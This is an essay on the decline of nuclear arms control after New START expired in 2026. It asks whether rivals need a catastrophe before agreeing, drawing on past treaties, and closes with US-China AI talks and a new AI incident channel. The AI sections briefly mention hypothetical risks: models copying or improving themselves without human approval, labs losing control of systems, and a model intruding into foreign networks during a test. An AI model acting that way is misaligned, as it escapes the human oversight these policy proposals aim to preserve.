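New START was in trouble before it expired. During Trump's first term, his negotiators insisted on including China, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* adds that in late 2020 Trump offered a short extension in return for new verification and a freeze on warheads, but Russia rejected the offer. President Biden agreed to a full five-year extension two weeks after taking office. Putin suspended Russia's participation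 in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and said it would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if Britain and France joined the talks.

Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Russia still promised to respect the treaty's main limits. In January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit slightly during parts of 2024, but was highly confident that it had not done so on a large scale. The limits thus largely held, but without inspections neither side could be sure that this would last.

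### Since February 2026

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" one (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, complained that New START had left out Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons, and he also wanted a response to China's growing arsenal. RFE/RL quotes him as saying that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate" in 2026.

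China's disarmament ambassador replied that his country would not join disarmament talks "at this stage", because the United States and Russia should cut their far larger arsenals first. The two countries could have negotiated without China, and Trump had told the *New York Times* in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

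This mutual restraint has no inspectors and no legal force. In *New START’s Expiration and the Need for Continued Nuclear Restraint*, the Deep Cuts Commission urged both governments to keep to the limits and resume talks. The commission brings together American, Russian and German specialists, much as Pugwash did. The experts still share an understanding of the problem, but they have had little success conveying it to their governments.

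Six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had refused to hold a dialogue under current conditions (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). But by October the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, which the Trump administration was pressing for (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*).

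Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated the 1985 sentence that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But they announced no arms control negotiations and set no timetable, as reported in Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration was neither ambitious nor binding.

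Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, is scornful of the whole document. He notes that the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers also repeated the sentence in January 2022, and that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. Reagan and Gorbachev, by contrast, followed their statement with an agreement to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals, and then with the INF Treaty. The new dialogue could still lead to something similar, since those agreements came about two years after the 1985 statement. For now, the declaration is evidence that three rivals will say they share a fear, but not that they will accept limits because of it.

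### Nuclear testing

The three governments also disagree about testing. In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed. It has 188 signatures, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country recently ratified it. But it is still not in force, because nine countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

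The major powers have nevertheless observed a voluntary halt to nuclear testing since the 1990s. In 2025 Trump ordered a return to testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. American officials have accused both countries of conducting very small nuclear tests, and in 2026 they specifically alleged a test at China's Lop Nur site in June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the available seismic data on the alleged test are inconclusive. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, said in October that no country was openly violating the treaty.

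Much the same problem stalled the test ban talks in 1958, though the explosions in dispute then were far larger. The treaty allows short-notice inspections that might settle such disputes, but only once it is in force. The NNSA (2026), the agency that manages American warheads, announced that the United States had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada in September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, which may make cheating harder.

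### The ban treaty and the survivors

While agreements between the nuclear powers were ending, other countries wrote a treaty based explicitly on what happened in 1945. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to make, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. At the United Nations, 122 countries voted for the text in July 2017. Its preamble refers to the "unacceptable suffering" of the *hibakusha*, the survivors of the atomic bombings, and of people harmed by nuclear tests. Survivors had spoken at the negotiations and at the conferences that preceded them.

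More than seventy countries have joined since, and the treaty took effect in January 2021. Its first review conference opened in late 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. No nuclear-armed country has joined, and neither has Japan, which depends on American nuclear weapons for protection.

The ban treaty is the clearest example of an agreement that the memory of Hiroshima helped to produce. Survivors' testimony persuaded countries without nuclear weapons, which had little to give up, but governments that rely on the weapons heard the same testimony and concluded that they still needed them. The treaty's supporters hope to strengthen the norm against using nuclear weapons until nuclear-armed states feel some pressure, but nine years is too short a time to judge whether this will work.

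Survivors founded Nihon Hidankyo, their best-known group, in 1956, during the protests that followed the Bravo test. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024 for its campaign against nuclear weapons and for showing through testimony why they must never be used again. The Nobel committee credited survivors with helping to create the nuclear taboo and warned that it was under pressure.

At the end of March 2025, Japan's health ministry counted 99,130 living survivors, down from a peak of about 372,000 in 1981 and below 100,000 for the first time. Their average age was 86, so a typical survivor was about six at the time of the bombings. The count also includes people who entered the cities within two weeks after the bombings and people who were still in the womb at the time, so the number who remember the explosions is smaller.

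### Whether fading memory explains the losses

Campaigners worry that people will care less once no survivors are left to describe the bombings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *No More Hiroshimas* describes attempts to maintain public interest through an art contest and a line of sweaters that an 88-year-old survivor helped to model. In *What Does It Mean to Remember Hiroshima as Bombs Drop on Gaza?*, Ross (2025) argues that official commemoration has already turned Hiroshima into an "abstraction", a symbol of peace and resilience more than a place where people were killed.

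They may be right about the public's feelings, and it is worrying that many Americans say in surveys that they would accept a nuclear strike if it worked better than other weapons. But fading memory is a poor explanation for the loss of the treaties. The arsenals grew fastest in the 1950s and 1960s, when every leader had lived through 1945 as an adult, and Americans have not turned against limits since. NTI reports a poll in which 91 percent of Americans, including 89 percent of Trump voters, supported caps on the American and Russian arsenals. Expressing such support takes little effort, though, and a president can safely ignore it if few people vote on the issue.

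Changes in the rivalry explain more of the loss of treaties. China's arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads, so a treaty with Russia alone no longer satisfies the United States. China sees no reason to accept limits when the United States and Russia each have thousands. Russia tied arms control to the war in Ukraine, and the United States thought it would be better off without the limits in the ABM Treaty.

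Renewed fear has not been enough to bring the limits back either. In October 2022, after Putin had threatened to use every means available to defend Russian territory, President Biden said that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban crisis. That crisis was followed by a hotline and a test ban, but no such agreement followed Biden's warning, and four months later Putin suspended New START.

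## Agreements without a catastrophe, and catastrophes without agreement

Nuclear history alone cannot show whether rivals need a catastrophe before they will agree, so it helps to look at other dangers. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that rivals may be willing to negotiate simply because both feel threatened by the same thing. His precedents include the ozone layer and infectious disease. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer before anyone could identify a victim, whereas Covid-19 killed millions of people and the treaty that followed is still not open for signature.

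### Antarctica and outer space

In the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of them and reserved the right to make their own. American newspapers imagined Soviet launch pads on the ice. In *Fifty years on*, Beck thinks that this was far-fetched given the missiles of the time and that governments mainly wanted to deny the continent to their rivals. He quotes John Heap, a British official, who attributed the Antarctic Treaty largely to a "fear of chaos" over the claims. Heap thought the parties gained little from it but would have lost a good deal without it.

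In May 1958, President Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries doing research in Antarctica to negotiate a treaty. Paul Berkman, writing alongside Beck, notes that Eisenhower had to overrule his Joint Chiefs of Staff to include the Soviet Union. After sixty secret meetings and a six-week conference, the twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Under the text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO 1961), nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a territorial claim, and no country may make a new one.

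The treaty also lets members inspect any station at any time (Musto, 2019, *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*). A few years later, the Soviet Union haggled over two or three inspections a year on its own soil. Inspections in Antarctica were easier to agree on because an inspector there could learn almost nothing that would help in an attack.

Fear of nuclear weapons did affect one clause of the Antarctic Treaty, the ban on nuclear tests. The United States at first opposed the ban because it hoped to keep the right to conduct tests in Antarctica, and Moore (2008) credits the anti-nuclear movement with influencing the outcome. The Bravo test contributed much to that movement and Hiroshima contributed something, so the treaty is not entirely an example of agreement without a disaster. But the bargain over territorial claims and bases did not depend on either event.

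The Antarctic Treaty has held. It had 58 parties in April 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) records that American inspectors visited stations that January, including Chinese and Russian ones. At the members' annual meeting in Hiroshima in May, China and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. The members evidently find it harder to agree on new rules than on the old ones.

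The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 copied some of the Antarctic Treaty's wording. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and military bases and weapons tests on the moon and other celestial bodies. A warning of sorts came in July 1962, when an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific disabled several satellites. The two superpowers endorsed a UN resolution against orbiting nuclear weapons in October 1963 and took just over three years to turn it into a treaty. They gave up little, because a bomb in orbit is harder to aim and control than a missile on the ground, which the treaty still allowed.

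Verification is much weaker than in Antarctica. Musto recounts that the United States wanted unrestricted inspection, while the Soviet Union insisted on advance approval and reciprocity for safety reasons. The resulting rules cover stations on the moon, which no country had, but not satellites. No country is known to have broken the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. But in 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied this and vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

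### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads hardly needed them. They were also cheap enough for poorer countries to make, so a general ban would favour the United States. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that the treaty also cover chemical weapons. In April 1972 governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making and stockpiling biological weapons.

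The Japanese army killed many people in China with plague and other diseases during the Second World War. But American officials shielded the scientists responsible in exchange for their data, and few people in the West knew about the attacks. Public memory of a disaster therefore played little part in bringing about the convention.

It also had no inspectors. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and produced anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Ken Alibek, one of its senior officials, said after emigrating that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Both sides may have feared the weapons, but the Soviet scientists did not believe that fear had made the Americans stop.

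In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992. The accident did not lead to inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Talks on adding them collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose defence and commercial secrets. The convention now has more than 180 members but still has no inspectors. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, an article on regulating made-to-order DNA, says that governments would struggle to agree on new obligations in today's political climate.

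### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the layer of ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they survive until they drift into the upper atmosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom, which takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then loses it to a loose oxygen atom. This frees the chlorine to start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

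The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, based on the theory and early models. Other producing countries did less. A framework treaty signed in Vienna in March 1985 committed governments to research but set no limits on CFCs.

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by roughly 40 percent in about a decade. Nobody had predicted such a large loss, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. Aircraft measurements made in August and September 1987 largely settled the question, but the researchers announced them two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September. The ozone hole made the negotiations more urgent, but the negotiators acted before they had proof of its cause.

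Substitutes helped change the producers' minds. DuPont, the largest, had stopped looking for them around 1980, but said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. American firms also preferred international limits to rules that bound only them. European producers opposed limits for longer.

The protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by 1999, gave developing countries ten more years and restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. It let the Soviet Union include factories it was already building in the baseline for its cuts. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase CFCs out entirely, and rich countries set up a fund to help poor ones comply. Every UN member has joined. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of one banned CFC, later traced mostly to eastern China. The emissions fell once they became public. Ozone over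 Antarctica should return to its 1980 level in the 2060s.

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these agreements, but it is a weak test of whether rivals can cooperate. The hardest bargaining was between the United States and its European allies, and no country's military security depended on ozone-depleting chemicals.

### Poison gas

Governments promised in 1899 not to use shells that spread poisonous gas, but both sides used them in the First World War. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured more than a million. A 1922 treaty that included a ban on gas never took effect. In June 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which prohibited the use of gas and germs in war. Countries could still make and stockpile gas, and many reserved the right to retaliate with it.

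The US Senate shelved even this protocol in 1926 and approved it only in 1974. Its opponents included the chemical industry, the army's gas service and veterans' groups, some of whose members had been through gas attacks. They thought that the country needed gas to deter others, or that it was no crueller than shellfire.

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against enemies who could not retaliate with gas. The European powers did not use it against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War, but they had large stocks and feared retaliation, so it is hard to attribute their restraint to the Geneva Protocol. Nuclear restraint since 1945 has been stronger, because it has extended to enemies who could not retaliate in kind.

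Only in 1993 did countries agree to ban the production of chemical weapons and allow inspections, after the Cold War had ended and Iraq had used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023, but Syria had used nerve gas in 2013. The aftermath of the First World War resembles the weak form of the claim about Hiroshima, because revulsion at gas lasted but for decades no agreement limited the weapons themselves.

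### Covid-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Every government knew of the danger and had suffered from it. A group of leaders proposed a pandemic treaty in March 2021, and the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO calls the first of its kind, on 20 May 2025.

The agreement lacks an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, WHO explained in May 2026, after another round of talks had failed. African countries insist that access to pathogens be tied to a share of the benefits, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). They propose that samples and data stay with countries or regions, and that manufacturers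 sign contracts to share benefits before gaining access. Others reply that companies may be able to get the genetic sequences anyway. Negotiators now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

The pandemic also made the United States and China more hostile to each other. Both governments saw the same danger, but each blamed the other for it. The United States took no part in the final negotiations and left the WHO in January 2026.

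### When a disaster changes policy

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a "focusing event", a term John Kingdon introduced in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kingdon thought policy changes when three things coincide: people notice a problem, somebody has a solution to offer, and the politics are favourable. A disaster mainly makes people notice the problem.

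Thomas Birkland defined the idea precisely enough to test it. He describes a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will get.

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska did visible damage and ended a deadlock in Congress, which had been arguing over oil spill bills for fourteen years. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were mostly invisible and people had already taken sides on nuclear power. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings attract enormous attention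 but seldom change policy, since each side uses the attention to promote the explanation it already favoured.

Covid-19 fit Birkland's definition poorly because it was neither sudden nor local, and officials knew about it weeks before the public. Congress passed eleven laws in response by August 2020, but these dealt with relief and treatment rather than preventing the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues thought larger reforms were likely once the pandemic receded. Congress passed some modest reforms in 2022 but never created the independent commission of inquiry that several members had proposed.

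The broadest test found even less evidence that disasters lead to reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared natural disasters in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with changes in those countries' disaster policies over the following four years. Most countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or deadly disasters reported no more than the others and, if anything, slightly less. The study may have missed some real reforms, because governments assessed their own progress and four years is a short time. Its results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that disasters reliably lead governments to prepare.

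All this research concerns domestic policy. A treaty between rivals is harder, because the politics must be favourable in both capitals at once. In 1945 the bombing of Hiroshima drew attention in both Washington and Moscow, but the solution available to Stalin was a bomb project.

### What goes with agreement

| Agreement | Harm beforehand | Who saw the danger | Time to agree | Cost of restraint | Has it held? |
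|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Minor clashes over claims | Governments | About 18 months | Very low | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Several disabled satellites | Governments and scientists | Three years from the UN resolution | Low | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Wartime attacks in China, little known abroad | Scientists and officials | Under three years from Nixon's decision | Low for the United States | No; the Soviet Union cheated for about twenty years |
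| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone loss, no identifiable victims | Scientists, then the public | 13 years from the theory, two from the ozone hole | Moderate, and falling with substitutes | Yes, with some cheating |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | About 90,000 deaths | Soldiers, publics and governments | Seven years from the armistice | Low, since stockpiles stayed legal | In part |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Nearly 15 million deaths in two years | Everyone | Four years from the proposal; annex unfinished | High for drug companies and for countries that supply samples | Not yet in force |

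Rivals can agree without a catastrophe, at least on limited matters, and a catastrophe does not guarantee a prompt or strong agreement. The size of a disaster is a poor guide to the agreement that follows, since the deadliest of these disasters led to the least finished treaty.

How much governments had to give up is a better guide to whether they reached agreement. In Antarctica, in space and (for the Americans) with germ weapons, they gave up things they did not much want. CFCs were valuable, but companies could replace them. Earlier work helped too. Scientists had already cooperated in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, governments had adopted the Vienna framework before the ozone hole was widely known, and the drafters of the Chernobyl conventions had IAEA guidelines to work from. Judging by the Biological Weapons Convention, verification seems to matter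 more for whether an agreement holds than for whether governments sign it.

Most of the agreements reached without a catastrophe required governments to give up little, so governments may still need a catastrophe before they will accept greater sacrifices. The ABM Treaty is some evidence against this, because both superpowers agreed to leave most of their cities undefended without a new disaster to prompt them, although the US Senate was already reluctant to pay for the defences.

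Six cases is a very small sample, and each is included because it produced a treaty that people remember. Dangers that led to no agreement are easier to overlook. In 2007 China destroyed one of its satellites with a missile, scattering thousands of pieces of debris that still threaten spacecraft, including China's own. No treaty yet bans such tests. A fair count would include many more failures to reach agreement, with and without a disaster, but nobody has a complete list of them.

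## American and Chinese talks on AI, 2023–2026

The United States and China began talking about the dangers of AI without waiting for a disaster. Since 2023 their leaders have agreed to hold official talks, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. These commitments, like the promises about Antarctica and outer space, require both sides to give up little, and they do not limit what either country may build.

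### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

At the start of November 2023, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China and the United States both signed its declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models might do catastrophic harm if people misused or failed to control them. On 15 November, President Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, and they agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Newspapers had reported that the two leaders might promise to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but they made no such promise that day.

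The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and there was no second round. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes this to the choice of delegates. In their account, the United States sent technical experts under two officials, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion then drifted into politics and trade.

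The two governments' statements afterwards suggest a deeper disagreement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, and they wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models, and American officials had said before the meeting that they would not negotiate over the restrictions. More engineers on the Chinese side might have improved the conversation, but they could not have settled whether the talks should cover chip exports.

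At their last meeting of Biden's presidency, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had said much the same in 2022, but this was new for China. Two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse a broader document on military AI at a conference in Seoul.

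MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each had its own reasons for it, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. This makes the Lima statement closer to the private decisions of American presidents not to use the bomb than to a treaty. It was also easy to agree to, since few leaders would want a computer to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not cover AI in early-warning systems, where a software error could mislead the human who makes that decision.

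### Unofficial talks

Scientists, company staff and former officials kept meeting when the governments did not. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have discussed military AI since 2019 and have worked on a shared glossary of terms. In 2023, staff from American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, as the *Financial Times* revealed in January 2024.

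The closest counterpart to the Pugwash conferences is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in October 2023. Participants include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most eminent computer scientist. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. They cited the cooperation of scientists and governments during the Cold War as a precedent.

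Nobody has yet traced an official decision to these meetings, but the Pugwash discussions of missile defences also went on for years before the ABM Treaty, so this is not a strong objection. A more serious difference is that some of the Soviet scientists who warned their leaders had built their country's hydrogen bombs, while most of the scientists in the AI dialogues are academics who do not run the companies that make frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

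### The gap, and the alarm over Mythos

The Trump administration that took office in January 2025 had little interest in diplomacy on AI safety. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States refused to sign the summit's statement, which China signed. In September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October, mainly to settle a trade dispute.

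Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva talks and the next formal ones. MacCarthy and Schonander date the change of mood to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to strengthen their defences. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access, but none was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

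So the same announcement could alarm the two countries for different reasons. American officials had to worry about criminals or rivals obtaining such a model, while Chinese officials had to worry that an American company already had one they could not examine. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to a version with added safeguards. It later lifted the order for the safer version but still limited the more capable one to approved American users.

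This resembles 1945, when only one side had the bomb, more than 1955, when each could destroy the other. The parallel is loose, because Chinese companies were also making powerful models. But it helps explain why a rival that hears a warning about AI may conclude that it needs a better model of its own, rather than want restraint.

### The Beijing summit

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for AI, to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. In a commentary on 25 May, Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) welcomed the summit for bringing AI into a "more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic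 dialogue" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

Even the summit's main slogan was ambiguous. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Liu compares the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concludes that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington promoted practical deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine for the whole relationship.

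Bessent's stated aim has a good precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required little of either superpower. But nearly all Chinese AI models are open source in the sense that anyone, including terrorists, can download and alter them. An effective rule against this would therefore burden China more than the United States, whose leading companies mostly keep their best models on their own computers. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that China would see pressure over open models as a covert attempt to hold back its industry.

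American specialists disagreed about what the dialogue should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted it to produce agreements that would constrain Chinese development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines on cyber operations, biological risks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both were asking for too much. They wanted officials and engineers to share methods for testing and controlling models, with neither side making its precautions conditional on the other's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action.

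Parallel action avoids the problem of verification, since neither side promises anything that the other must check. For the same reason, it cannot restrain a government that thinks precautions would put it behind. Each country may well require a safety test that delays a company by a few days, regardless of what the other does, but if safety required delaying a new model for a year, each government would want to know that its rival was waiting too. Parallel action is probably the right place to start, but it does not cover the cases in which the countries would most need an agreement.

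### The September agreement

The first official exchange took place as part of a trade negotiation. On 4 September Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing mid-month talks on AI risks, with Bessent leading the American side. Three days later the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two sides were communicating about AI, according to Chinesepress.com (2026). On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the first dialogue had been part of the latest round of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

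Xi was by then in Washington on a state visit from 23 to 25 September. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a direct channel for warnings about AI incidents. The White House included the agreement in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed it seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' wording side by side.

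| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

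The texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. The oddest difference is that the American text calls AI "super intelligence". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and now uses the term for AI in general. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, so the American agreement on "SI incidents" is no sign that his government fears superintelligence in that sense. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese government published its own list within a day and wrote "AI" throughout.

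CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) concluded that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The American and Chinese armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It is unclear which of the two arrangements officials would use if an AI system caused a military incident.

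### What the incident channel lacks

Commentators compared the new channel to the hotline of 1963. Bessent had focused on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

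A direct line is useful only if people know when to use it. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

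The 1971 accord on nuclear accidents and the convention that followed Chernobyl were more specific, since both defined the events that a government had to report. An AI incident is harder to define. A model might break into a foreign company's computers during a test, or a criminal might use it to attack a power grid, and in either case the developer's government might not know for days. The developer would usually find out first, so the channel also depends on developers telling their governments promptly.

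Governments also have a reason to stay silent, because reporting a dangerous failure reveals something about what their models can do and how well they control them. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in weapons inspections. A government might be much more willing to use the channel to deny responsibility for an attack than to admit that it had lost control of a secret military system.

It is not clear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 8 October a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the exchange was still due. The new Board of Trade, which deals with tariffs, first met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry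 announced the meeting six days later. The AI dialogue might also have met without the news coming out until afterwards, as happened in September.

Treating AI as part of the trade relationship puts it before negotiators who meet often and have the attention of both presidents. But it also places AI safety alongside tariffs and chips, the subjects that disrupted the Geneva talks. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep the dialogue separate from export controls for this reason.

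### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day of their joint declaration with Putin. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

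Bessent first said the understanding covered "any military decisions", but then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first version would require a human to take part whenever a ship's automatic defences fired at an incoming missile. A rule that applied only to the start of major operations would let a general order an invasion and leave every later choice of target to machines.

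The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's own view rather than an agreement between the two men. It also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

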